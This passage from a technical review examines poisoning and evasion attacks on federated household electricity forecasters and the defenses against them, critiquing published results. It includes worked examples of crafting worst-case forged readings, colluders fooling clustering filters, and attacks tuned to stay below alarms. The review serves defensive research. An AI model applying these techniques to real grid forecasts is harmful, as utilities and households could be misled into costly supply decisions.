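Without an attack, both systems had a MAPE of 9.7%, and sign voting converged after 40 rounds instead of 47. The table shows the MAPE under attack, averaged over five runs, first for the undefended system and then with sign voting.

| Hostile clients | Data poisoning | Model poisoning | Collusion |
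|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% / 10.1% | 20.1% / 9.9% | not tested |
| 20% | 25.7% / 12.2% | 27.1% / 10.8% | 19.3% / 11.2% |
| 30% | 38.9% / 17.3% | 42.2% / 14.1% | 34.0% / 14.0% |
| 40% | not tested | not tested | 39.5% / 16.4% |

Sign voting prevented most of the damage at every share of hostile clients. When three in ten clients were hostile, model poisoning more than quadrupled the undefended error but raised the defended error by less than half. Husnoo and colleagues call the remaining increases in error insignificant, but they report no statistical test, and an increase from 9.7% to 17.3% would matter to anyone buying power based on the forecast.

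Without a defense, collusion raised the error less than either separate attack did, both at 20% hostile clients and at 30%. At 20%, the error was 19.3% under collusion, compared with 25.7% and 27.1% under the separate attacks. This is odd, because attackers who can use both methods should do at least as well as attackers limited to one. The paper doesn't give the size of the disturbances or the formula for the falsified updates, so the colluders may have used weaker versions of them. The study therefore doesn't show that collusion adds harm, or that sign voting withstands colluders who plan around it.

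The defended results suggest that the attacks were not designed to get around sign voting. Sign voting held up better against model poisoning than against data poisoning, but a client that falsifies its update can send any pattern of signs, including the pattern that poisoned data would have produced. A model-poisoning attack designed for this system would therefore have done at least as much damage as the data poisoning. Husnoo and colleagues list stronger attacks as future work.

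The way they divided the data also made the server's task easier. They shuffled the customers' data before splitting it among the ten clients, so each client held a similar random mixture from many homes. This removed the differences between households that help colluders disguise their updates. Their theoretical guarantee against model poisoning likewise assumes that the data is identically distributed and that fewer than a quarter of the clients are hostile. Even then, its bound on the distance from the best model never falls below the starting distance, so it doesn't show that training makes any progress.

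Some of the figures are unreliable too. For data poisoning at 30% with no defense, the paper reports an MSE of 0.73 and an RMSE of 1.24, but that MSE implies an RMSE of about 0.86. Averaging over runs cannot explain this, because an average RMSE is never higher than the root of the average MSE.

### Filters light enough for a meter

*Securing Intelligent Networks* (Manzoor, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, presents several defences for devices with little memory or bandwidth. The simplest is federated random layer aggregation (FedRLA). In each round, the server picks one layer of the network at random, and the clients send only that layer.

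Manzoor tested it with five homes in British Columbia, one of them hostile, over 20 rounds. The mean absolute errors, in kWh, were:

| Attack on the update | FedAvg | FedRLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.076 | 0.080 |
| Scaled by a random factor | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Replaced by random weights | 0.124 | 0.109 |
| Signs reversed | 0.190 | 0.081 |
| Random noise added | 0.270 | 0.0805 |

FedRLA also sent 3.56 times less data than FedAvg. Manzoor attributes its resilience to an attacker being able to damage only one layer per round. However, the server averages in that layer at full weight without checking it. The benefit may come largely from sharing less. A comparison with homes that train alone would show how much, but the thesis chapter does not include one. The test used a single attacker, so it provides no evidence about collusion.

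The second defence, LBAA-FedAvg, does inspect the updates. For each layer, the server sorts the clients into two clusters. If the distance between the two centres is larger than the distance between any two members of the same cluster, it discards the smaller cluster for that layer and averages the larger one. Otherwise it uses FedAvg. A client with one corrupted layer can still contribute its other layers, which would be lost if the server rejected whole updates.

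Manzoor tested this with ten clients, and the attackers reversed the signs of one layer. With up to 40% of clients hostile, the average MAPE stayed at about 2.8%, the same as without an attack. At 50%, the error rose sharply because the server could no longer identify the honest cluster. Clustering made training 19% longer.

Manzoor made these ten clients by cutting a single load series from PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, into ten pieces of 2,267 readings, rather than using ten households. The honest clients were therefore very similar, and clients with reversed signs were far from them. Colluders who choose plausible values can make the same rule discard honest clients. In the earlier example with four copies of 0.4, the best split puts the five values of 0.4 and the 0.7 in one cluster, and 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6 in the other. The centres are 0.775 apart, and the widest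 gap within a cluster is 0.7, so the rule accepts the split. It then discards the smaller cluster, made up of four honest households, and sets the weight to 0.45, whereas plain averaging would have given 0.76.

Manzoor's third defence, Fed-InA, keeps a running score for each client. A client gains points when it falls in the larger cluster and loses points when it falls in the smaller one, and its score determines its weight in the average. Fed-InA targets an attack that wastes resources without reducing accuracy. Hostile clients slightly shrink some values in the first layer at random, which keeps the model from converging, so a server that waits for the error to stop improving continues training. With half the clients hostile, training took 263 rounds instead of 72. Fed-InA cut this to 120, while LBAA-FedAvg and three other defences did not detect the attack.

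Under this attack, with every client hostile, 485 rounds of communication use about 0.0003 kWh per device. The thesis gives 276 kWh because Manzoor applies a per-gigabyte rate to a 38-kilobyte model as though it were 38 gigabytes. A fixed cap on the number of rounds would limit the damage further.

Fed-InA's treatment of unusual clients is a bigger concern for household forecasting. When Manzoor gave one honest client a different consumption pattern, the client's score fell towards zero and the shared model stabilised after about 15 rounds. Manzoor counts this as a success with varied data, but a household whose demand changed because it bought an electric car would lose its influence on the shared forecast.

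Rong, Zhou and Wu (2026) tested two of the standard rules on real homes in *A Hybrid Federated Learning Framework for Enhancing Privacy and Robustness*. Each of their ten clients was a different British household, so the differences between them were natural. The task was not forecasting, however, but load disaggregation: estimating how much power a washing machine uses from the household's total. Hostile clients either added random noise to their updates or set every weight to 1,000. The mean absolute errors, in watts, were:

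| Hostile clients | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.1 | 28.3 | 27.4 |
| 20% | 34.6 | 31.9 | 27.9 |
| 30% | 42.1 | 38.3 | 31.4 |

The combined method first discards suspicious updates with multi-Krum and then trims the extreme values of each weight. Rong and colleagues report that it limited the increase in error to about 15% with 30% hostile clients. They measure that increase against a model that had already lost some accuracy to a privacy measure. Compared with the unprotected model's error of 24.9 W without attackers, the increase is 26%. The rules used alone deteriorated well before their theoretical limits, under attacks that were not disguised. The table does not separate the two attacks, so it is unclear which caused the damage.

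Filtering updates by their overall size is no safer. Zhang and Sikdar designed such a filter for models that classify power quality and found that their own attack could defeat it.

### Inspection conflicts with encryption

The median, Krum and clustering all require the server to see each client's update, which brings back the risk that updates leak readings. In *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Learning for Residential Short-Term Load Forecasting*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) reconstructed a household's load data from its gradients after ten steps of a known attack.

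Secure aggregation lets servers compute the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. It relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into shares. Suppose a household wants to contribute the number 7. It picks a random line that starts at 7, such as 7 + 2x, and sends one point's height to each of three servers as a share, 9 at x = 1, 11 at x = 2 and 13 at x = 3. The real system does this arithmetic in a way that makes a single share look random, so one share reveals nothing about the 7. Any two servers together could recover the line and its starting point.

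A second household contributes 5 with the line 5 + 4x, so the servers receive 9, 13 and 17. Each server adds its two shares, which gives 18, 24 and 30. These lie on a line that starts at 12, the sum of 7 and 5. At least three households must take part, because with only two, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's.

Now suppose the second household submits 500. The servers obtain 507, which does not reveal whether any household sent an absurd number, or which one did. The protocol used by Dong and colleagues detects cheating only by the parties that run the calculation and does not check whether a client's input is honest.

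In principle, the servers could compute a median or a Krum score on the hidden values. Addition requires little computation because each server works on its own shares, but comparing two hidden values requires the servers to exchange messages, and a median needs many comparisons for each of thousands of weights. Even addition can become slow. For 30 households, it took about one second per round with three outside servers but 488 seconds when every household acted as a server, partly because up to six parties ran on one machine.

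Dong and colleagues avoid inspecting updates. Their system has no central server, and in each round a random subset of households averages its models under encryption. This took only 0.16 to 0.39 seconds for groups of three to five. In a test attack, 3 of 30 households added 0.2 to the weights they sent in every round. After more than 1,000 rounds, the distance of the weights from their best values had grown by 9%, a smaller increase than under FedAvg. The paper does not report how the attack affected forecast accuracy.

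They attribute the resilience to the random selection, which stops attackers from taking part in every round. But random selection does not reduce the attackers' average effect. In a plain average of 30 households, three attackers shift each weight by 3 × 0.2 / 30 = 0.02. A random group of three contains an attacker about 28% of the time, and a single attacker then shifts the group's average by 0.067. Averaged over all possible groups, the shift is again 0.02. The advantage may come from the rounds without an attacker, in which honest households can undo some of the damage. The 30 households also came from a single cluster with similar consumption, so honest training moved their models in much the same direction.

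Husnoo and colleagues encrypt the sign votes in their design with the Paillier scheme, which lets the server add up the votes without reading them. The defence works only if every vote is +1 or −1, but the server can't see whether a client has encrypted 1,000 instead. The clients would have to prove that their hidden votes are valid, and the paper describes no such check. The clients also add random noise to their votes to protect privacy, but the reported effect of the noise looks wrong. A smaller privacy parameter, ε, should mean more noise, yet the errors at ε = 0.01 are identical to those without any noise, while at ε = 0.1 the undefended MAPE jumps to 26.4%.

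Rong and colleagues leave the updates readable but have clients send only the layers that changed most since the previous round. This gives an eavesdropper less information, and the server can still filter what it receives. Withholding a fifth of the model raised the error from 24.9 to 27.3 W. Rong and colleagues say the method gives no formal privacy guarantee, and they did not try to reconstruct any readings to measure the protection it offers.

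Another compromise is to encrypt updates within small groups and let the server inspect only the group averages. This is a form of bucketing and reduces tolerance to attackers in the same way. Privacy requires at least three households per group, and one attacker can spoil a whole group, so a median over the groups would tolerate attackers in only about one sixth of households in the worst case. Larger groups would hide each household better but lower that limit. The local retraining tested by Sievers and colleagues avoids the conflict because each home repairs its own copy of the model and nobody needs to read its update.

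## How can forged inputs mislead a forecaster that was trained cleanly?

An evasion attack alters the readings or weather data that go into a particular forecast, without changing the model's weights. Robust aggregation does not protect against this, because a model built only from honest updates still responds to whatever inputs it receives. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, notes that only a few papers have tried to strengthen evasion attacks.

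Most research on evasion concerns classifiers, where an attack succeeds if it changes the label. A forecaster outputs a number, so the attack's success depends on how far it shifts that number. Given a forecaster f and true inputs x, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes f(x + δ) as high or as low as possible, while keeping each entry of δ between −e and +e. The limit e represents the largest change that would escape notice.

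### The worst case for a linear forecaster

A linear forecaster multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A change δ shifts the forecast by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Each term in this sum is at most e × |wᵢ|, and it reaches that value if the attacker raises inputs with positive weights by e and lowers inputs with negative weights by e. The largest possible shift is therefore

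e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Reversing all the changes lowers the forecast by the same amount.

Suppose a household forecaster uses four past readings, with b = 0, and the attacker may change each reading by 0.1 kWh:

| Input | Weight | True reading (kWh) | Forged reading (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last half-hour | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| The half-hour before | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Same time yesterday | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
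| Same time last week | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The true readings give a forecast of 1.12 kWh and the forged ones give 1.26 kWh, which is 12.5% higher. The difference of 0.14 kWh is the 0.1 kWh change in each reading multiplied by 1.4, the sum of the absolute weights. Adding 0.1 kWh to all four readings would have raised the forecast by only 0.10 kWh, because the second weight is negative.

Random errors of ±0.1 would typically shift this forecast by about 0.08 kWh, since they partly cancel. The gap between planned and random changes widens as the number of inputs grows. *FEMUS-Nowcast* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) repeats an argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. With n inputs of average absolute weight m, the worst-case shift is e × n × m, whereas the typical shift from random errors grows only with the square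 root of n. For 48 equally weighted half-hourly readings, a planned change shifts the forecast almost seven times as far as a random one typically does. Tusher and colleagues worked with sky photographs, which have far more inputs than a meter record, and the strongest attack multiplied the RMSE of their solar forecasts by 5 to 16.

Attackers may also be limited in how many inputs they can alter. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes a sparse attack that alters only the inputs to which the load forecast is most sensitive. In the example, forging only the last reading shifts the forecast by 0.07 kWh, half as much as forging all four.

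Forecasts for several hours ahead can amplify a forged reading. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, analysed a forecaster that feeds its own predictions back in to reach later hours. If that feedback loop is unstable, the worst-case error can grow exponentially with the length of the forecast. In the simplest case, the model multiplies the last value by w at every step. An error of 0.1 kWh in the last reading then grows to 0.31 kWh after 12 steps if w = 1.1, but shrinks to 0.03 kWh if w = 0.9.

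### Following the slope of a neural network

A neural network has no single weight for each input, but it does have a slope: the rate at which the forecast changes when one input changes slightly. Close to the true inputs, the slopes play the part of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses them in the linear formula, and to raise a forecast it sets

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + e × sign(slope for input i)

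The slopes change as the inputs move, so a single large step may miss the worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, recalculates the slopes after each one and brings any input that has moved beyond the limit back within it. If the attacker wants a large error in either direction, both methods can follow the slope of the error instead.

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, ran such attacks on a convolutional network that forecasts household power use one step ahead from minute-by-minute readings, which ranged from 0 to 1. On one household's record, an FGSM attack gave an RMSE of 0.117 at e = 0.05 and 0.237 at e = 0.15. At e = 0.15, taking several steps raised the RMSE to 0.287, and adding momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, raised it to 0.348.

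Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues propose a rule for choosing when to attack. It produced errors up to 2.42 times as high as an existing attack did, with both altering fewer than 10% of time steps at similar rates. The results tables give no error for clean inputs, so they don't show how much either attack raised it. The rule picks time steps with unusually wide prediction intervals, which are a sign of uncertainty, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe them as moments when the model is confident. They measured error only at those steps, so part of the higher error probably comes from demand that was hard to predict anyway.

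### Forged temperatures and Swiss demand

An attacker can mislead a forecaster without tampering with a meter if the forecaster also uses weather data from an outside service. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on hourly demand for all of Switzerland from January 2015 to May 2017. Their forecasters used past load, the time and season, and temperature forecasts for several cities. The attacker could change only the temperatures, each by no more than a fixed number of degrees.

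They compared three levels of access:

- White-box: the attacker calculates the slopes directly from the model's weights.
- "Learn and attack": the attacker trains a substitute model on historical data, attacks the substitute and hopes that the forged temperatures also mislead the real forecaster.
- "Gradient estimation": the attacker has no historical data but can query the forecaster. It nudges one temperature up and then down by a small amount d, and estimates the slope as the difference between the two forecasts divided by 2d.

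The table shows the MAPE when the attacker may change temperatures by up to 4°F, or about 2.2°C:

| Forecaster | Clean | Learn and attack | Gradient estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neural network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

All three models were accurate on clean data, but the attacks multiplied their errors by six to eight. For the recurrent network, which processes its inputs in time order, temperature changes of at most 1°F moved the forecast by more than 500 MW in some hours. With changes of up to 5°F, errors exceeded 1,200 MW. Swiss demand in the study was usually between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, so these shifts are roughly 5–8% and 13–18% of demand.

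A real change of 1°F is unlikely to move national demand by 5%. The linear argument probably explains the attack's strength. The attack can push the temperature for each city and hour in whichever direction the model is most sensitive to, which creates a pattern that weather would rarely produce. Comparing neighbouring cities might reveal this pattern even when each temperature looks plausible on its own.

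Gradient estimation did about as much damage as the white-box attack, which suggests that hiding the weights offers little protection if outsiders can query the model freely. Chen, Tan and Zhang trained the substitute model on the same data as the real one, which made the substitute-model attack easier than it would be in practice. They acknowledge that a smaller or different dataset could weaken it.

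### Staying below an alarm

A fixed limit on each input only crudely approximates the checks that an operator might run. Anand and Pappas model the check itself. Their attacker changes the inputs along the gradient and stops when one more step would set off an alarm. They tested this on forecasts of one large customer's electricity demand, made 12 hours ahead from the previous 84 hourly readings.

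The results for electricity cover only forecasters that had already been adversarially trained, meaning trained on altered inputs. The attack raised the mean absolute error from 46 to 225 kW when the alarm checked whether the input looked like normal data, and to 108 kW when the alarm reacted to large forecast errors. The second alarm goes off when the combined error exceeds 400 kW, so if the check covers all 12 hours, the average error cannot pass about 115 kW without triggering it. The measured damage therefore depends heavily on how the operator sets the alarm. A stricter setting would reduce the error an attacker could cause undetected, but it would also cause more false alarms than the two or three a year in this test.

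Anand and Pappas also designed an attack that needs no slopes. It scales the whole input history up or down, because a good forecaster given a history that is 10% higher will usually produce a forecast about 10% higher. The calculation requires the alarm threshold and the true future demand, which a real attacker would have to estimate. On the electricity data, the attack did about as much damage as PGD with small or moderate steps. The paper's main result, at least 33% more error than PGD, comes from a comparison with small-step PGD, which sometimes had very little effect. On a dataset of daily births in the United States, for example, it raised the mean absolute error only from 379.1 to 379.5.

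### What federation gives the attacker

In the Swiss experiment, an attacker without the model had to imitate or query it. Under FedAvg, the server sends every client the complete model, so any participant has white-box access and can calculate the slopes on its own machine. That participant can behave honestly throughout training, so the server has nothing to detect.

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, first presented in 2022, describe themselves as the first to study this threat, which they call internal evasion. They gave 40 clients different mixtures of photographs to classify and compared attacks by participants with attacks by an outsider. The table shows the share of images that victims classified correctly:

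| How clients train | What a participant knows about the victim's model | Clean images | Attack by a participant | Attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Everything | 93% | 0% | 2% |
| Personalised federated learning | It resembles the participant's own | 76% | 13% | 21% |
| Each client alone | Very little | 38% | 33% | 38% |

The outsider attacked using a model from a separate FedAvg run, which may explain why it did nearly as well as a participant on these photographs. On two other datasets, outsiders reduced FedAvg's accuracy to 13% for celebrity faces and 25% for fake news, while participants again reduced it to zero.

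On the photographs, clients that trained alone avoided the attack but lost most of the model's accuracy. On the fake news data, however, they were more accurate than FedAvg even without an attack (79% against 61%). Training alone may also be better for some electricity forecasters, such as those in the European test by Abbasi and colleagues, where FedAvg would have exposed the model to every participant without improving the average forecast.

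Personalisation makes the attack harder because the attacker's model no longer matches the victim's. Kim and colleagues found that further local training of a FedAvg model steadily increased its resistance, although accuracy eventually fell as clients overfitted their own data. Sievers and colleagues used local retraining to repair poisoned household forecasters. This might therefore help against evasion too, but they did not test that. Collusion weakens the protection. When up to three hostile clients with different personalised models averaged their forged changes, they misled more victims than one client could.

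Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, offer a theory of when an attack built on one client's model will work on another's. They studied FedProx, a version of federated learning that penalises clients for moving their models far from the shared one. In each round, two clients start from the same model and drift apart as they train on their own data. The proof limits how differently a forged input can affect them:

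|attacker's loss − victim's loss| ≤ L × η × D × S

The loss measures how wrong each model is on the forged input. L limits how quickly the loss changes with the weights, η is the learning rate, D is the difference between the two clients' data, and S grows with the number and size of the local training steps. The theorem as printed adds D and S, but the proof multiplies them. If the two clients' data match, D is zero and the forgery misleads both models equally. If the data differ, the bound allows the attack to fail but does not guarantee it.

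In their experiments on two image datasets, with 10 or 100 clients, attacks transferred better between clients with similar data. Undefended models classified between 76% and 98% of clean images correctly, but fewer than 1% after an attacker changed each pixel by at most 3% of its range. Accuracy fell this low even when the clients' data differed strongly, perhaps because FedProx keeps their models close together.

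The theory doesn't apply directly to demand forecasting. D compares how often each label, such as "cat", occurs in each client's data, and the proof assumes that images with the same label follow the same distribution for every client. Forecasting has no such labels, and the readings themselves differ between households.

### Knowing the model and reaching its inputs

A hostile household that knows the shared forecaster perfectly still can't alter its neighbour's readings. An attacker can reach a spam filter, one of Kim and colleagues' examples, by sending the victim a message. But a home forecaster takes its inputs from the home's own meter, so the attacker would have to break into that meter or tamper with a source that many homes share, such as a weather feed. One forged weather feed could shift thousands of forecasts in the same direction.

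The attacker can also misreport its own consumption to a utility that forecasts the total for an area. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with this kind of control over some of the meters, though the forecaster is not federated and the attacker can only query it.

The effect on the forecast depends on how many meters are compromised and whether they push it in the same direction. Suppose a utility applies the four weights from the earlier example to the combined readings of 1,000 identical homes and forecasts 1,120 kWh. If 50 compromised meters each change their readings by 0.1 kWh, in the directions that raise the forecast most or in those that lower it most, the forecast moves by 50 × 0.14 = 7 kWh, or 0.6%. If each meter chose at random whether to push the forecast up or down, the typical shift would be only about 1 kWh. Attackers with the shared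 model would know which readings to raise and which to lower, so they would only need to agree on whether to push the forecast up or down.

### Tests on federated energy models

Researchers have rarely tested evasion on a federated load forecaster. One exception is Wahyud's simulation, which used synthetic demand data. Chen, Tan and Zhang; Anand and Pappas; and Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attacked forecasters trained in one place, while Kim and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues attacked federated classifiers. None of these experiments measured how many megawatts of error a participant could cause by using its copy of a shared forecaster to forge inputs.

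The closest test on real household data concerns anomaly detection, which classifies a day's consumption as normal or abnormal. Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, used three years of hourly readings from 19 homes in London, Ontario. They treated all the recorded days as normal and created abnormal ones by inserting sudden drops and spikes. They then trained an LSTM and a transformer, another type of network for sequences, on clean data, and altered every day in the test set. The table shows the share of days that each model classified correctly:

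| Model | Clean | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, centralised | 95.7% | 94.0% | 50.6% | 18.1% |
| LSTM, federated | 91.6% | 91.4% | 49.8% | 25.6% |
| Transformer, centralised | 96.2% | 93.1% | 38.7% | 17.9% |
| Transformer, federated | 86.7% | 86.1% | 34.1% | 27.1% |

Random noise did almost no harm, while the planned changes reversed most of the detector's verdicts in several cases. The share of verdicts reversed does not translate into forecast error, because a small change can flip the verdict on a day close to the detector's threshold but might move a demand forecast only slightly.

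Telila and colleagues say that both attacks succeeded more often against the federated models. Their table supports this for FGSM, which changed 53% of the federated LSTM's classifications and 49% of the centralised LSTM's. But PGD changed fewer of the federated LSTM's classifications (79%) than of the centralised LSTM's (87%). The transformers show the same pattern for both attacks. Because the attacker also had full knowledge of the centralised models, the experiment could not measure how much an attacker gains by receiving the model as a participant in federated training.

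The comparison between FGSM and PGD has a similar problem. FGSM changed each reading by 0.5 on the model's input scale. The PGD procedure, as printed, takes steps of 0.5 without limiting the total change, so the ten steps used in the experiment could move a reading by up to 5.0. Telila and colleagues credit PGD's success to its repeated adjustments and observe that its forgeries looked closer to the original data than FGSM's did, but PGD's ability to make larger changes may also have helped.

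They also used the forged days to poison training. In this test, nine of the 19 homes altered 30% of their training data before each round, and the server took a plain average of the updates. The federated LSTM then classified only 23.5% of clean days correctly after PGD poisoning and 36.6% after FGSM poisoning. With PGD, accuracy was 72.5% when 10% of homes were hostile and 49.2% when 20% were.

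## What protects a forecaster from forged inputs?

A defender can train the forecaster to react less to altered inputs, or check the inputs before each forecast. Robust aggregation cannot catch forged inputs, because they arrive after training and don't change the model's weights. If each home runs the trained forecaster on its own meter, the server never receives the readings.

### Training on forged examples

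Ordinary training looks for weights w that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input:

min over w of the average of [ max over δ of loss(f(x + δ), y) ], with each entry of δ between −e and +e

The inner maximum is an evasion attack that the defender runs against its own model. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered inputs, with the true outcome y unchanged.

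If an attacker can change each reading by at most e, the attack can add at most e × S to a linear forecaster's error, where S is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose e is 0.1 kWh. Forecaster A has an error of 0.10 kWh on unaltered readings and S = 1.4, so its worst error under attack is 0.24 kWh. Forecaster B has an error of 0.12 kWh and S = 1.0, so its worst error is 0.22 kWh. Adversarial training minimizes the worst error, so it selects B, although ordinary training would select A for its slightly lower error on unaltered readings.

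A neural network has no such formula, so defenders approximate the worst change with FGSM or PGD. In *SAFE* (2026), a system for brain-signal data, each client alters examples from its own data and trains on them, so no data leave the client. The server then combines the resulting models as usual. Clients normally train on some clean examples too. *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025), a design for industrial devices, sets aside 30% of each device's data for altered examples.

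### The price in computation and accuracy

Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, on top of the pass that updates the weights. Ten steps multiply the computation by about eleven, while single-step FGSM doubles it, which is why *SAFE* uses FGSM for weak devices. In the microgrid test by Banerjee and colleagues, a round took 70 to 100 seconds. If gradient calculations took up all of that time, training with ten-step PGD would lengthen each round to between 13 and 18 minutes, and 100 rounds would take about a day.

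Adversarial training also works better with larger networks. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained two networks on a standard set of small photographs. The small network correctly classified 66.6% of clean images and 54.3% of attacked ones. The large one, which needed five times the memory, reached 79.7% and 56.8%. The paper's own system splits the large network into modules that devices train one at a time. This cut the memory needed from 302 to 60 megabytes, with accuracy of 77.8% on clean images and 59.2% on attacked ones. The microgrid forecaster was much smaller than either network, so the extra passes in adversarial training would probably burden a meter more than the model's size.

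The server could take over this work. In *DART*, Bekdache and Shanbhag (2025) let clients train normally and then harden the averaged model on the server with a public dataset. On a small edge-AI computer, the older methods they measured took 1.9 to 21.5 times as long as FedAvg and used 1.9 to 5.7 times the energy. They aimed to resist natural faults in photographs, such as blur, and did not test attacks. A utility could try the same with public load records, though deliberate forgeries are harder to resist than blur.

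Xiong and colleagues' undefended image classifiers fell below 1% accuracy under attack. The team also tested federated adversarial training and added their own input filter, which learns to damp the parts of an image that attacks exploit. The table shows the share of images that one of their networks classified correctly, and the last two columns give the worst result from four attacks.

| Images and data split | Clean, undefended | Clean, adversarially trained | Attacked, adversarially trained | Attacked, with input filter |
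|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, IID | 94.5% | 93.5% | 78.0% | 79.9% |
| Objects, non-IID | 87.0% | 86.1% | 45.1% | 49.9% |
| House numbers, IID | 97.8% | 95.7% | 42.9% | 45.6% |
| House numbers, non-IID | 95.3% | 93.6% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

Accuracy on clean data fell by only one or two percentage points, but the protection shrank by more than a third when clients' data differed, as household data do. The tradeoff is similar in language models. In *SafeLM* (2026), adversarial training raised a federated model's accuracy on manipulated text from 63.7% to 74.2% and lowered its accuracy on clean text from 87.3% to 85.1%.

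The best evidence for forecasting comes from a centrally trained model. Anand and Pappas trained their electricity forecaster on clean data, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 attacked windows, about 3% of the training data. Its mean absolute error on clean readings fell from 48.2 to about 46.3 kW, which they attribute to less overfitting. They don't report the forecaster's error under attack before fine-tuning, so the electricity results don't show whether fine-tuning made it more resistant.

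Results on other series suggest that fine-tuning may not have made the forecaster more resistant to attack, because most of the improvement came from better forecasting overall. For river flow, fine-tuning reduced the error under attack from 12.06 to 10.10, but it reduced the error on clean data more, from 10.62 to 7.35. The attack therefore added 1.44 to the error before fine-tuning and 2.75 after it. For daily births, the attack added about one unit both before and after fine-tuning, and for road traffic, its effect shrank by 8%.

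The other weakness of adversarial training, as Xiong and colleagues note, is that it works only against the kinds of attack in the training data. The four attacks they tested were all closely related to the PGD attack they trained on. A load forecaster trained to withstand changes of 0.1 kWh per reading may still fail when an attacker raises every past reading by a third. The method also relies on honest participants. *Novel Evasion Attacks Against Adversarial Training Defense for Smart Grid Federated Learning* (2023) reports that it failed to protect electricity-theft detectors once hostile clients joined the training.

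### Limits, totals and alarms

The simplest check is a plausibility limit. A home without solar panels cannot have negative consumption, and no home can draw more than its connection can carry. These limits stop crude forgeries, but they rarely catch changes of 0.1 kWh or 1°F, which were enough for the attacks described earlier.

An operator can catch subtler forgeries by learning what normal data look like, but this method also produces false alarms. Anand and Pappas tested an input alarm that uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a window of readings and then rebuilds it. The alarm flags windows that the network rebuilds badly. It gave four or five false alarms a month for a single customer, far more than their alarm for large forecast errors, and still allowed more damage. The error alarm compares each reading, when it arrives, with earlier forecasts of it, so it can reveal a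 bad 12-hour forecast only once those hours have begun. By then, the operator may already have bought power based on that forecast.

Utilities can also check household readings against the feeder, the line that supplies a neighbourhood. A sensor at the head of the line measures the total supplied, which should match the sum of the readings plus losses. Suppose 1,000 homes use 1 kWh each in a half-hour and 50 compromised meters each add 0.1 kWh, making the reported total 5 kWh, or 0.5%, too high. If losses and meter errors normally vary by 1%, the check will miss this. With 500 compromised meters, the gap grows to 5% and stands out. Attackers can keep the total unchanged by raising some readings and lowering others, which would mislead forecasts for single homes but largely cancel out in a forecast for the area.

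The feeder comparison suits federated systems because it needs only the sum of the readings, which secure aggregation can supply without revealing any home's data. It would not identify which meters sent false readings. It also does not detect a forged weather feed, which the operator would have to compare with a second provider's. None of the forecasting studies discussed here measured how many forgeries this comparison would catch.

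### Forecasting from half the readings

*Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the forecaster itself as a detector. The forecasters are large pretrained models that can forecast series they have never seen and accept inputs of any length. The defender splits a history of, say, 480 hourly readings into odd-numbered and even-numbered readings and makes a forecast from each half. In genuine data, both halves follow the same daily pattern, so the two forecasts should agree. A forgery tuned to the full sequence tends to lose its effect when half the readings are missing, and the forecasts diverge. The defender sets the threshold for agreement from clean data alone, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

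In the main tests, across three models and three energy datasets, the detector wrongly rejected 0% to 7.2% of clean inputs and missed 0% to 8.7% of forged ones. In a test on regional demand in northern Illinois, it missed at most 1% of forgeries made with full knowledge of the forecaster's weights, but it rejected 3.9% of clean inputs, or about one false alarm a day for a forecast updated every hour.

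Ma and colleagues argue that random choices, such as how to split the readings, protect the detector from attackers who know about it. They tested this with an attack that altered only 40% of the readings and was not optimised to make the forecasts from the two halves agree. The detector missed 1% of those forgeries. The attack by Anand and Pappas that scales the whole history might evade the detector without that optimisation, because raising every reading by 10% should raise both forecasts by about 10% and leave them in agreement.

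### Detection and repair at a control centre

Rejecting an input leaves the operator without a forecast, so Shi and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, added a repair step. Their forecaster runs at a local control centre that collects readings from many meters. The forecasts go to a virtual power plant, a business that pools small generators, batteries and flexible loads and trades on the electricity market. The forecaster is again a large pretrained model with frozen weights. The attacker controls some of the meters but can only query the model.

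The detector examines 256 hourly readings at a time. Besides the ordinary forecast, the system makes an internal one: it predicts the later part of the window from the earlier part, so that it can check the result against readings it already has. Six small networks, which the paper calls specialist agents, then examine different evidence:

- the hour, weekday and season
- the shape of the ordinary forecast, such as its peaks and trend
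- the shape of the internal forecast
- differences in regularity between the internal forecast and the readings
- the errors of the internal forecast
- the verdict of a classifier attached to the forecaster, which re-examines suspicious windows after smoothing them and then after splitting them into odd and even readings

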